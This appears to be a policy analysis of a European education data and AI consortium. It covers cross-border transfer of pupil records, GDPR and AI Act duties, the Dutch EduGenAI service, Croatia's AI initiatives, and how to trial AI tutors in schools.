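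Before a school sends data, it needs proof that the request comes from a real school and from someone entitled to act for that school. In the Netherlands, school boards use a national register to authorise suppliers to exchange data on their behalf. All primary and secondary schools and 99% of vocational institutions use it, and it supports nine services, according to Kennisnet's *Jaarverslag 2025*. A European exchange would need a similar register in each country and a way for one country's systems to consult another country's register.

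Both schools also need a legal basis, a rule that permits one to send the data and the other to receive it. Without one, the transfer is unlawful no matter how well the data is encrypted or otherwise protected.

To protect the record in transit, the sending system encrypts it with the new school's public key, and only that school's private key can decrypt it. An operator in the middle can deliver the record but can't read it. Encryption doesn't help if a criminal has taken over an account at the receiving school, because the system will decrypt the record for anyone using that account.

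The exchange needs a log of who requested which fields, when and on whose authority. The log should leave out pupils' marks, or it will become another copy of the record. A person or an automated alarm also has to check the log for unusual requests, such as one for 400 pupils' records at three in the morning.

Finally, schools must be able to correct mistakes after a transfer. Each record needs an identifier and a version number so that the new school can replace an incorrect mark instead of storing it alongside the corrected one. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, an organisation that corrects personal data must normally inform everyone it has shared the data with.

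### An illustration: from Rijeka to Koper

Luka is an imaginary 12-year-old in year 6 of a primary school in Rijeka. In January his family moves to Koper in Slovenia. The example shows how a transfer could work and does not describe an existing service. Croatian and Slovenian law may require different data fields.

When a pupil changes schools in the Netherlands, school software fills in part of the transfer file automatically, according to Zone.college's *Overdrachtsinformatie 2025 2026*. This part covers the pupil's name, date of birth, sex and national number, contact details for the pupil and parents, the old and new schools, and the year group. The software can fill in these fields only if the old school has kept them complete and up to date. Teachers then decide what else the new school needs. *OKR versie A en B* (2025), a Dutch school guide, tells them to send relevant information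 about support and leave out the rest.

| Information about Luka | Send it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, parents' contact details | Yes | The new school needs them to open a record and reach his family |
| Old school, year group, latest certificate, marks since September | Yes | They help teachers place him and continue his lessons |
| Foreign languages he has learned | Yes | Schools in the Koper area also teach Italian |
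| Current support for a reading difficulty | Only the parts teachers need | His teachers should know what helps, not read every assessment |
| OIB, his Croatian personal identification number | No, unless a law requires it | A code for this one transfer can identify the record |
| Mark in Catholic religious education | No | It can reveal his family's beliefs, and Slovenian state schools do not teach the subject |
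| Notes on conversations with his parents, old disciplinary notes | No | They could prejudice new teachers and have little use in lessons |
| Passwords, records of the apps he has used, data about classmates | No | The new school has no reason to hold them |

Even a pupil's year group can be misread when it is sent to another country. Primary school lasts eight years in Croatia and nine in Slovenia, and most Croatian pupils in year 6 are the same age as Slovenian pupils in year 7. If the software copied only the number 6, the school might put Luka in a class of younger children. A good system would send his year group with the country and his date of birth, and let a teacher in Koper decide which class he should join.

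Under the GDPR, the data controller decides why and how personal data are used, and the data processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The roles below are the most likely ones for Luka's transfer.

| Step | Controller | Processor | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luka's parents enrol him, and the Koper school requests his record | Koper school | Supplier of its administration software | An impostor makes the request, or the system finds another pupil with the same name |
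| The Rijeka school checks the request and selects the fields | Rijeka school, perhaps jointly with the Croatian ministry | CARNET and its suppliers | Staff send the whole file, or nobody answers during the holidays |
| An exchange service delivers the encrypted record | Each school for its own part of the exchange | The service's operator and its hosting company | The service fails, or the operator keeps a copy |
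| The Koper school checks the record and stores it | Koper school | Supplier of its administration software | The translation changes the meaning of a support measure |
| The Rijeka school later corrects a mark | Each school for its own copy | CARNET, the exchange operator and the Slovenian supplier | The correction does not reach Koper |

It is least certain who the controller is on the Croatian side. A school enters the marks in e-Dnevnik, but CARNET cannot change the register without the ministry's consent, which suggests that the ministry at least partly decides how the system uses data. If the school and ministry are joint controllers, they must agree who answers which requests, but Luka's parents can still exercise their rights against either. EDU-EDIC would be a processor if it only delivered records on instructions. If it began to decide which data to collect and what to do with them,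 it would become a controller.

The transfer might have no legal basis, even if it were technically possible. *OKR versie A en B* explains that Dutch schools don't ask parents to agree to a transfer, because the law obliges them to send a report to the new school. Such a duty in national law may not extend to a school in another country. Croatia and Slovenia would have to check whether their laws allow a direct transfer and, if necessary, amend them. Until then, Luka's parents could ask the Rijeka school for a copy of his data and take it to Koper themselves, but the Koper school would need a way to check that nobody had changed it.

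### A central database

In a central system, schools enter data in one national register, where other authorised users can retrieve it. Croatia's e-Matica works this way. If Luka had moved to Zagreb instead, his new school could have taken over his entry there.

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, has a government system called DISCIMUS. The Flemish education agency AGODI supplies pupil numbers from it to Katholiek Onderwijs Vlaanderen, the umbrella organisation for Catholic schools, so the organisation no longer runs its own September count. It says this has reduced paperwork for schools. Its *Analyse oktobertelling 2025* reports the latest count, which covers 749,397 pupils.

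A central register is convenient because each fact has one official version, but it also gives an intruder more to steal than separate registers would. In 2026, CARNET plans to distribute its computing over a system that stays available when one part fails, which should make e-Dnevnik and e-Matica more reliable. This would reduce the harm from a breakdown but not from a theft, because an intruder who gains access to the register could still reach the same data.

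Nothing EDU-EDIC has announced suggests that it wants a single European register of pupils. Such a register would be hard to justify for eight countries, because it would have to hold every pupil's records even though few pupils move abroad in a given year.

### Direct exchange between schools

The records can instead stay at each school until another school needs them. The Dutch transfer service OSO sends a pupil's report from the old school to the new one. Nearly all primary and secondary schools use it, according to Kennisnet. *Verkenning Kwaliteitsalliantie Leermiddelen* counts about 6,500 primary and 1,460 secondary schools in the Netherlands, with some 2.4 million pupils. OSO is therefore good evidence that direct exchange can work for a whole country.

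OSO has been less successful outside ordinary transfers. A smaller number of schools also use it to prepare applications for special education. Kennisnet wanted to change the data standard for these applications, but agreed with the ministry that the organisations involved did not support the change enough. EDU-EDIC's members will have to settle similar disagreements without sharing a country, a language and a ministry, as these organisations do.

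A break-in at an average Dutch school would expose the data of about 300 pupils, but one at a supplier that hosts many schools' records would expose far more. Dialogic found that nobody has a complete overview of where Dutch school data are stored, partly because suppliers also rent servers from the big technology companies. An exchange can therefore appear decentralised in its design even though a few companies hold most of the data.

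The Netherlands also has a central register of pupils, run by DUO, so it combines the two designs. Croatia and Slovenia could do the same. Each would keep its national system, and the two systems would exchange a record only when a pupil moved. This is probably the most practical solution for EDU-EDIC, since CARNET would need to build one connection instead of asking every Croatian school to build its own.

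### Wallets for certificates

With a digital wallet, the learner holds a copy of the data. The school issues a certificate signed with its private key. The learner stores the certificate in an app and shows it to another institution, which uses the school's public key to check that it is genuine and unchanged. The issuing school doesn't need to answer a request or know where the learner is applying.

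The Dutch eduwallet should let learners store and share proof of their identity and results. Npuls, the programme developing it for vocational and higher education, is taking the European work on wallets into account, according to the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap. The wallet is still in development, so it has no usage figures yet.

The technology has had a longer trial in the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure, the network that EUROPEUM now runs. Around the time of EUROPEUM's founding in 2024, CoinGeek reported that the network had 40 nodes across the continent and that most of its applications concerned digital certificates. As members of EUROPEUM, Croatia and Slovenia could use the network to check which institutions are entitled to issue certificates, while the certificates stayed in people's wallets. The node count does not show how many students have used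 the network to enter a university or get a job.

Wallets are better suited to sharing a finished diploma than to transferring Luka's records when he moves. He is too young to manage his own records, so his parents would have to control the wallet. They might leave out, perhaps for good reasons, a report about bullying or learning difficulties that his new school needs. A legal duty to transfer records would give the school this choice instead. For a pupil of 12, the two countries would probably want to transfer the essential record directly and use a wallet only for certificates the family wants to keep.

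| Design | Use so far | Harm from one break-in | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | DISCIMUS supplies counts for 749,397 pupils in Flemish Catholic schools | Potentially everyone in the register | One failure can affect every school |
| Direct exchange | Nearly all of about 8,000 Dutch schools use OSO | About 300 pupils at an average school, far more at a shared supplier | Weak security at a single school or supplier |
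| Wallet | Eduwallet in development; European network with 40 nodes in about 2024 | Usually one person's certificates | Schools still hold the originals, and a stolen signing key lets criminals forge certificates |

The last row can mislead, because a wallet limits what a thief gets from a phone but leaves the data at the school that issued the certificate. If Croatia gave every pupil a wallet and kept e-Matica as it is, a break-in at e-Matica would do as much damage as before.

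### Edu-V and the reluctant suppliers

Most school data go to the companies that provide textbooks, exercises and tests, not to other schools. Edu-V is meant to improve these exchanges with companies. The Dutch National Growth Fund awarded the programme €34.3 million in 2022, according to the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap. School organisations, the ministry and the trade associations of publishers, distributors and software suppliers set up the programme together.

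To earn the quality mark, a supplier joins the Edu-V system and has its applications assessed. Products with the mark use the same standards for data exchange and meet agreed requirements for privacy and security, according to FOREU4ALL's *Quality mark Edu-V*. A teacher could then see results from several companies' exercises without copying them by hand.

Edu-V also has a model contract between schools and suppliers, which turns the GDPR's duties for processors into specific terms. According to Kennisnet, only participants may use this version of the contract, but a supplier that leaves Edu-V may keep it until its contract with the school ends. This spares the school from renegotiating in the middle of a school year. A separate Kennisnet service for managing such contracts had reached 93.3% of primary and secondary school boards by the end of 2025.

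Suppliers have been slower to adopt the technical standards. In 2025 Kennisnet finished moving its catalogue of learning materials to an Edu-V standard, and let small publishers send a simple spreadsheet if they could not implement the whole standard. But three years after the programme received its money, Kennisnet had to postpone the same move for Leermiddelen in beeld, a tool for secondary schools, because too few suppliers had connected.

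The Dutch Court of Audit asked why the government would consider giving the Edu-V foundation a statutory task only after 2031. The state secretary at the time replied that the parties needed time to develop the system and regulate themselves. If that failed, the government would look into forcing companies to take part. Voluntary rules may well produce better standards, because the companies that must apply the standards help write them. But they also let a large supplier delay adopting the standards, which holds up the schools that depend on it.

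If EDU-EDIC's members require a standard in their contracts, Kennisnet's spreadsheet option would be worth copying, because the requirement could otherwise exclude the small European companies the consortium wants to support.

Dutch schools can give suppliers a code, the ECK-ID, in place of a pupil's name. The code is already widely used, and Kennisnet's service issued 1,000,161 unique codes in 2025. It no longer shields a pupil's identity if an app also asks for the pupil's name.

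### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR gives children special protection because they may be less aware of the risks of having their personal data processed. It still allows schools to handle a great deal of pupil data, usually without consent. Schools have to record attendance and marks, so they normally rely on a legal duty or a public task. Consent would be a poor basis because schools must keep these records even if parents refuse or withdraw it.

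Consent matters more when a service is optional. If a provider offers an online service directly to children and relies on their consent, a parent must give or authorise that consent for a child under 16. Countries can lower the age to 13, so the same app may need different rules in Croatia and Slovenia.

Schools may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose and must delete the data when that need ends. Health data and information that reveals religion need stronger justification. Schools must also explain what they do with the data in language a child can understand. When a system is likely to create a high risk for pupils, the controller must assess that risk before processing their data. A European exchange of children's records would almost certainly require such an assessment.

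A supplier needs a contract that limits it to the school's instructions, and it must get permission before bringing in another company. Nobody has a full overview of where Dutch school data are, so checking compliance with this rule appears harder than writing it into a contract.

The GDPR's right to data portability is narrower than what the consortium means by portability. It applies when an organisation processes data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, and it doesn't cover data that a school needs for a public task. Luka's parents can ask for a copy of his marks, but they probably can't use the portability right to make the Rijeka school send them directly to Koper in a standard format. If EDU-EDIC wants all pupils to have that option, its members will have to provide it through national law or the rules of the common service.

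Even a country with well-developed exchanges may have gaps in its laws. In February 2026 the Dutch government responded to advice on a bill that would amend four education laws to give various uses of personal data in primary and secondary education a firmer legal basis, according to Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State* (2026). A common European service might need similar changes in all eight countries, and the consortium cannot make them itself.

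### Reuse for planning and research

The best case for reusing school data is for figures that identify nobody. The Flemish Catholic schools had 5,689 fewer pupils in the latest count than a year earlier, a drop of 0.75%. Birth figures had pointed to a decline in kindergarten numbers of 0.23% in Flanders and 4.37% in Brussels. A school board can use such figures to decide where to close a class or hire a teacher without knowing any child's name.

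Automatic counts still need careful reading. A dashboard for Dutch primary schools draws on the national register and is updated weekly, according to DUO's *Toelichting dashboard PO*, but its pupil numbers include children who have left during the school year. By that definition, Luka's old school would still count him after he moved to Koper. If Slovenia counted the same way, a European total would include him twice.

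Researchers need more detailed data to find out, for example, whether pupils who move between countries fall behind and which kinds of help work. Neither Croatia nor Slovenia can easily answer this alone, because each country's records on a pupil end when the pupil moves away. The GDPR allows for such work by generally treating research and statistics as compatible with the purpose the data were collected for, provided that there are safeguards such as codes in place of names.

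Codes don't make people anonymous, however. If only one boy, Luka, moved from a Rijeka primary school to Koper in January, anyone who knows him could recognise him in a table that gives the month, the two towns and the year group, and then read his marks. Researchers could avoid this by working in a secure system that lets them export only results for larger groups.

*Beleidsadvies basis ICT-infrastructuur Funderend Onderwijs* (2024), a policy advice for Dutch primary and secondary education, warns that pupils and parents often don't know what data schools and suppliers collect, including results, or what happens to the data. This makes it hard for them to object. Díez-Gutiérrez (2026), reviewing research on technology companies in education, argues that data collection leads to surveillance and leaves teachers with less control over their teaching. Díez-Gutiérrez wants public infrastructure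 and democratic control of data, which supports part of EDU-EDIC's plans. But a public exchange that made records easier to combine could also extend surveillance, by ministries instead of companies.

Better information for families would answer some of these objections, but it is easily postponed in favour of other work. In 2025 Kennisnet postponed a planned consent dashboard because it had lower priority, but completed the other improvements to the register schools use to authorise data exchange. EDU-EDIC could avoid the same delay if the first version of any exchange included a page where parents can see who has received their child's data.

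### Pupil data and the training of AI

Reusing pupil data to train AI models is harder to defend than using it to count pupils. A model that gives feedback in Croatian might improve if it were trained on thousands of real essays and teachers' comments, and commercial developers have less reason to collect these for a small language. But essays can mention family problems, illnesses and the names of friends. Bok and colleagues point out that AI depends on gathering as much data as possible, which conflicts with the principle of collecting as little as possible.

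Under the GDPR, a school that collected an essay for marking needs a legal basis to give it to a company for training. The school must also show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, unless it obtains consent or a law permits the use. Consent is doubtful if a family fears that refusing will affect how the school treats their child. A supplier that trains its own product on pupils' work without the school's instructions becomes a controller and must justify the use itself. The research provisions may help a university, but a company cannot rely on them just by calling product development research.

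Data is also difficult to delete once a model has been trained on it. A school can erase an essay from its server, but the model may have memorised parts of it, and removing them can require retraining. It is therefore safest to remove a child's data before training begins.

The data could also stay where they are. Erik Kikkenborg, who chairs GÉANT's task force on education, describes platforms for training AI on data in several places without moving sensitive data across borders. He presents this in *Digital Education Infrastructure in Practice* as an idea for researchers, not yet a service for schools. If EDU-EDIC adopted this approach, a model would train in Croatia on Croatian essays and in Slovenia on Slovenian ones, and only the changes to the model would leave each country. This would avoid collecting children's essays in one place, but the training would still need a legal basis,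 and the changes to the model can sometimes reveal information about the essays.

EDU-EDIC's members could test much of this without real pupils' data. Teachers could write sample essays, or adult volunteers could contribute their old schoolwork. If a model trained on these texts gave useful feedback, the members would have little reason to ask for children's essays. Otherwise, they would know how much real data might improve the model before asking parents to accept the risk.

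## AI tools for schools: plans, legal duties and evidence from trials

EDU-EDIC's published plan for AI is one sentence long. According to the European Commission, the consortium will foster "the development, adoption and scaling" of trustworthy and effective European AI tools for education, but it has not yet announced a tool. When the Dutch minister Tielen welcomed the founding, she gave "AI-supported reviewing of schoolwork" as an example of new technology that schools find hard to keep up with, but didn't say that EDU-EDIC would build it. The example matters because EU law is much stricter about software that assesses pupils than about software that helps teachers plan lessons.

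### Developing, adopting and scaling

Development, adoption and scaling are separate tasks, and an organisation can do one well and fail at the next. Suppose a Finnish company develops an AI maths tutor. Before teachers in Croatia can adopt it, someone has to translate it, match it to the Croatian curriculum and show them how to use it. To scale it from ten schools to a thousand, CARNET would have to connect it to the national log-in and answer questions from all of them, and somebody would have to pay for the computing every month.

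The Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap) took part in the exploratory talks on the consortium with SURF, SIVON, Kennisnet and NOLAI, a programme that develops AI for primary and secondary schools and studies its effects on teaching and society. NOLAI's presence suggests an interest in new tools, and SURF's suggests an interest in shared infrastructure, but neither shows which task EDU-EDIC will put first.

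The Dutch ministers rank AI third among their priorities for digital autonomy, after log-in and the storage of educational data. Pupils and students already use commercial AI models heavily. But educational organisations told the ministry that, although they are tied to particular suppliers for office software, they are not yet tied to any for AI and can still avoid becoming so. This is the main argument for building a public AI service now.

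### The four layers of the Dutch service

SURF and the Npuls programme are building such a service with Dutch vocational colleges and universities. Its two main parts are an AI-hub, which gives access to many models, and EduGenAI, the website where teachers and students use them. *Dag van de interoperabiliteit*, a presentation for SURF (Vromans, 2025), divides public AI services into four layers.

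| Layer | Its task | In the Dutch service |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | People type questions and add documents here | EduGenAI, with an interface from two Amsterdam institutions |
| Hub | Connects the interface to the models | AI-hub |
| Models | Produce the answers | Open models and commercial ones, including OpenAI's |
| Infrastructure | Supplies the processors, storage and networks | SURF's own data centre, and commercial clouds for some models |

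The separation lets an institution replace one layer and keep the others. SURF has connected the AI assistant in Nextcloud, the open-source file-sharing software, to the AI-hub in a test environment. A teacher could then use the hub's models from within Nextcloud. If a better model appeared, SURF could add it to the hub without users having to learn a new website.

This works only if the makers of other programs allow it. Vromans ended the presentation by asking the audience how to configure Microsoft 365 to work with other companies' language models. If Microsoft offers no practical way to do this, schools that write and store everything in Microsoft 365 will find Microsoft's own assistant easiest to use, however good the public hub is.

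### A question on its way to a model

*New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025), by the Dutch consultancy Privacy Company, describes EduGenAI's design. The company carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for SURF while developers were still working on the service, so some of the measures below were plans at the time. In an imaginary example, Daan, a teacher at a vocational college, wants ten practice questions on a chapter about electrical safety.

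1. Daan opens EduGenAI, chooses a model and adds the chapter. He also selects a "persona", a saved set of background information, which he has written for his first-year students.
2. EduGenAI offers him only the models his college permits. The college can restrict its staff to models on SURF's own servers, or also allow commercial models and search engines.
3. The service removes his internet address, cookies and other identifiers from the request.
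4. A filter masks personal data in the text. If Daan has left a student's name in his notes, the model should not receive it.
5. The hub passes the request to the model. With an open model on SURF's servers, the text stays in SURF's data centre in Amsterdam. With an OpenAI model, it goes to Microsoft's Azure cloud.
6. Daan reads the questions and corrects a mistake. He can then switch to another model and continue the same conversation.

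The filter in step 4 can't catch everything. It may recognise a name but miss a phrase such as "the only girl in the welding class", which identifies a student just as well to anyone at the college. *UvA AI Chat* describes a similar service for staff and students at the University of Amsterdam. The university tells users never to upload documents with lists of students, patients or research participants. Schoolteachers need the same rule, even with the filter.

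EduGenAI is designed to keep the chat history on the user's device by default instead of on SURF's servers, so an intruder at SURF would not find years of conversations in one place. But primary school pupils often share laptops, so one child might open another's chat, and a child who moved to a different laptop would lose the conversation. If a chatbot gave a pupil dangerous advice, the school might also have no copy of the chat to investigate.

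SURF still handles data about users' accounts, the technical running of the service, requests for help and visits to the website, acting as a processor for the institutions. Any operator needs some of these records to divide the costs and investigate misuse, but it can log the time, model and length of a request without keeping the question itself. SURF and the institutions have chosen to be joint controllers for the quality of the content, because they want to learn together which models suit which tasks.

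Privacy Company identified 12 data protection risks and concluded that SURF and the institutions could reduce all of them to a low level. That conclusion holds only if SURF meets every development goal and the institutions help test the measures. Privacy Company could not yet test how accurate the answers were or how the service affected human rights. EDU-EDIC could reuse much of the assessment, but it would need a new one for children, who are less likely to notice a wrong answer or to know what to keep private.

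### Money and rollout

EduGenAI was a pilot for most of 2026. In February it was open to teachers, support staff and a limited number of students, according to Utrecht University's *EduGenAI* (2026). Applicants filled out a form and waited about a week for a link. In May, University of Groningen's *UG Explores Possibilities of EduGenAI* (2026) announced a pilot in only two of the university's programmes.

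The vocational colleges and universities have together added €5 million to the Npuls money to develop and expand the service. In July the Dutch ministers said the target was to make EduGenAI available to all these institutions by the end of 2026. In September, SURF (2026) announced that its members in vocational and higher education would get access to "SURF AI", an AI infrastructure for teaching and research, from January 2027. Both services come from SURF and Npuls, so SURF AI probably builds on EduGenAI and the AI-hub. If so, the rollout is only weeks behind the target.

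Some people may not use the service even when they get access on that date. The ministers warned that institutions would feel forced to make their own arrangements with big technology companies if the public service came too slowly or offered too little. The University of Twente, one of the pilot universities, has since begun a trial of Microsoft's Copilot for 250 employees, according to *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026). Copilot works inside Microsoft's other programs and can use the files and messages an employee has there. SURF still sees some privacy risks in Copilot, despite Microsoft's improvements.

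The Twente trial shows what a public service has to compete with, but it doesn't prove that EduGenAI has failed, because EduGenAI is for teaching and Copilot also helps with office work. Henk Swaters, Twente's head of information security, told Kuipers that many employees were already using AI products that the university didn't provide. Schools are likely to be in the same position, so a safe public tool that arrives in three years will have to win over teachers who already use another one.

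Primary and secondary schools are further behind. The ministry has asked Kennisnet to study whether they should have a similar service, and Kennisnet is coordinating this work with SURF. EDU-EDIC could take up the results once the study is finished, but a service for adults will have to be adapted for eight-year-olds.

### Models made elsewhere

The public institutions in this design control the interface and the hub, but other organisations make most of the models. EduGenAI's planned selection included models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Llama) and the French company Mistral. The University of Amsterdam acknowledges that it doesn't control how the model behind its chat service is trained. It does control the filters, the permitted questions and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

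The importance of this dependence varies with where the model runs. If OpenAI or Microsoft closed an account, the OpenAI models would stop working for the account's users that day. SURF's servers in the Netherlands process the University of Amsterdam's requests to Llama. If Meta stopped publishing new versions of Llama, it couldn't switch off the copy SURF already has, so SURF could keep using the ageing model while it looked for another. Hosting Llama doesn't change the choices Meta made in training, such as how much Croatian text to include.

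Public institutions could eventually use European models instead. The University of Amsterdam names GPT-NL and EuroLLM as possibilities, and the consortium for language technologies, to which Croatia belongs, is working on open multilingual models. The hub makes a later switch easier because users can keep using the same website. But teachers will notice if the answers get worse, so a European model has to be good enough at the tasks they use it for, in both Croatian and English.

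Europe also needs enough computing capacity. SURF has chosen Eurofiber to house a large AI computing centre in Groningen, according to IO+'s *Eurofiber gaat Groningse AI-fabriek huisvesten* (2026). Researchers, educational institutions, governments and companies will have access, so schools will have to share it with users who have larger budgets. The Dutch government expects its supercomputer to open in late 2027 or early 2028, and school services can't use it before then.

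### Croatia's starting point

Croatia has done more to teach about AI than to supply it. In February 2026 CARNET published guidelines for the responsible use of AI in primary and secondary schools, including vocational schools. Cedefop's *Croatia* (2026), from the EU agency for vocational training, calls them a national framework and says they cover both the benefits and the risks of AI. The guidelines recognise that AI can improve teaching and learning, and their title specifies use with a sound teaching purpose. A teacher following them would therefore start from what pupils should learn and then decide whether AI helps.

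Guidelines of this kind help teachers decide whether pupils may use a chatbot for homework, but they don't provide a safe chatbot, and CARNET can't enforce them like a law. Croatia has no known public service comparable to EduGenAI. EDU-EDIC's founders want to avoid bringing AI into classrooms through Microsoft and Google, but that would be the quickest way in Croatia, because every pupil and teacher there can already activate Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace.

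BrAIn, CARNET's main AI project for schools, focuses on AI literacy and critical thinking. According to Bug.hr, it has made Croatia one of the few countries to introduce AI into the primary school curriculum. Juraj Bilić, who leads BrAIn, also devised and led e-Schools, the programme that equipped Croatian schools. His experience of testing technology and introducing it nationwide would be useful to EDU-EDIC, whose members have to do both.

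Bilić's role as vice-chair of the Council of Europe's committee on AI and education gives CARNET early knowledge of possible new rules. At the meeting where it elected Bilić, the committee discussed standards for AI in education, the protection of educational data and ways to evaluate educational technology. It supported further work on a legal instrument for AI systems in education, which could be a binding treaty or a recommendation. A treaty would bind only the countries that ratify it and would apply in addition to EU law. If EDU-EDIC designed a tool without following this work, it might have to change the tool later.

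### What the AI Act forbids and restricts

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their use. The same language model can therefore be almost unregulated when used to write a worksheet but strictly regulated when used to mark an exam.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. The ban would probably not cover software that infers a pupil's frustration from typed words, although the GDPR would still apply.

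Annex III of the Act lists four uses in education as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to schools
- evaluating what people have learned, including when the result steers their further learning
- assessing the level of education a person should receive or will be able to reach
- monitoring students during tests to detect forbidden behaviour

The Act places most of the duties for these systems on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and offers it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, use suitable training data, document how the system works, keep automatic logs and make human supervision possible. It must also show that the system is accurate and secure enough. For education uses, the provider checks its own compliance and doesn't need an outside inspector.

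A school that uses a high-risk system has duties too. It must follow the system's instructions for use, appoint competent people to supervise the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using such a system. Few school offices could do all this alone, but CARNET or EDU-EDIC could prepare most of the paperwork once for all schools with the same system. Someone at each school would still have to supervise it.

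These duties were originally going to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a company can sell a school an AI marking program without meeting the high-risk requirements. The GDPR already applies, including its limits on important decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. The postponement probably helps companies with products on the market more than it helps EDU-EDIC, which may not have a director before spring 2027 or a tool of its own before December 2027.

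### Three tools under the rules

The table sorts three imaginary tools for a Croatian secondary school.

| Tool | What it does | Position under the AI Act | What the school can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom camera | Infers from pupils' faces who is bored or anxious | Banned | Not use it, even if parents agree |
| Essay marker | Suggests marks that teachers enter in e-Dnevnik | High-risk, with full duties from 2 December 2027 | Use it with trained supervision, and ask the provider how it will comply |
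| Question writer | Drafts practice questions, which a teacher checks | Neither banned nor high-risk | Use it without entering pupils' data |

The essay marker is still high-risk even if a teacher approves each mark. A tired teacher with 90 essays may accept almost every suggestion, which is one reason the Act requires effective supervision. The high-risk category excludes systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task and don't pose a significant risk, such as a program that sorts essays by class. This exception never applies to systems that profile people.

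The question-writing tool would also probably become high-risk if its maker added a function that marks each pupil's answers, tracks the pupil's weaknesses and chooses the next exercise. It would then be evaluating learning and using the result to steer further learning. Many AI tutors work in roughly this way, so EDU-EDIC can't assume that a tool is lightly regulated because it gives no official marks.

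EduGenAI avoids the problem by not supporting high-risk uses such as assessment or fraud detection, according to what the University of Twente (2025) told its teachers in November 2025. This keeps the service simpler, but teachers can still paste an essay into a general chatbot and ask for a mark. Under Article 25, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a general system in a way that makes it high-risk. A college that told its staff to mark essays with a chatbot could therefore take on those duties.

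The same article is a reason for EDU-EDIC to define its role precisely. If it develops an essay marker, or puts its own name on a company's marker, it can become the provider and will need staff who can carry out a provider's duties. If it only tests and recommends a company's product, the company normally remains the provider. Supporting adoption is therefore legally easier than developing a tool, but it gives the members less control over how the tool works.

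The Act may also affect Croatia's existing systems. CARNET supports enrolment in secondary schools. Software that only adds up points by rules people have written is generally not AI under the Act. But if CARNET added a model that predicted which pupils would do well in which school, the result would be a high-risk system for admission. CARNET's analytical system, which studies patterns in learning, might also count as high-risk if schools began to use AI predictions from it to place pupils in groups.

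### Whether AI helps pupils learn

An AI tool can meet every legal requirement without helping students learn. *Friend or foe?* (2026), a report by the European Commission's Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture, concludes that the effect of generative AI on learning depends on how students use it. In experiments, students who used it to extend their own knowledge tended to learn more, while those who copied its answers without thinking could learn less. The report finds the same pattern in PISA 2025, but this is weaker evidence because PISA is a survey, and pupils who already do well may be better at using AI.

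The same AI tutor could therefore help one pupil and harm another. Suppose two pupils are stuck on the same equation. One asks for a hint, tries again and explains the step in her own words. The other asks for the answer and copies it. Both hand in correct homework, but only the first is likely to solve a similar equation in a test. Requiring pupils to attempt the equation before the tutor shows a solution might reduce this harm, though they could still turn to a general chatbot.

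This is awkward for EDU-EDIC, because the European Commission wants the consortium to help narrow the digital divide in education. If stronger pupils make better use of an AI tutor, the tutor can raise a class's average score while widening the gap between the best and weakest pupils. The members would have to publish results for different groups of pupils to detect this.

An AI tutor that explains fractions well in English may explain them badly in Croatian, and only a trial in Croatian classrooms can show whether it does.

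### What a supplier of tools can do with this evidence

If pupils learn from an AI tutor only when they use it well, EDU-EDIC's success will depend on teachers having time to show them how, as well as on the software. If the consortium has €1 million for a tutor, it would probably do better to spend part of it on teachers' time and lesson plans than to spend it all on extra functions. This is an inference, so the members should test a tool together with its lesson plans before they pay for every school to have it.

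They could do so by introducing a tool in stages. CARNET might invite 200 schools to apply, draw lots for 100 to start in September and let the others start a year later. Until then, the second group would provide a fair comparison. The log-in system could count how often pupils opened the tutor, without anyone reading their conversations. A written test taken without AI could measure what they had learned.

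Such trials need many pupils. Researchers often express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.25 lifts an average pupil from the middle of the comparison group to above about 60% of it. To detect that gain reliably, researchers would need about 500 pupils if they could assign pupils individually. They usually have to assign whole classes, whose pupils resemble each other because they share a teacher. With classes of 25, and 15% of the variation in scores lying between classes, they would need about 2,300 pupils in just over 90 classes. Detecting a gain of 0.1, which might still be worthwhile for a cheap tool, would take more than 14,000 pupils in nearly 600 classes. Reliable scores from earlier tests of the same pupils would reduce these numbers.

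Croatia could run the smaller trial alone but would struggle to run the larger one for several tools at once. Eight countries could share the work and use the same test design, which is a clearer advantage of a consortium than building another chatbot. Each country would still need enough of its own classes in the trial to find out whether each tool works in its language.

The results should affect what EDU-EDIC pays for. A contract could pay for development first, then provide more for a trial, and release the largest share only if pupils learn more than the comparison group. Small companies can't wait two years for their money, so the early payments would have to cover the trial. The contract should also let the members stop if results get worse, before the tool reaches every school.
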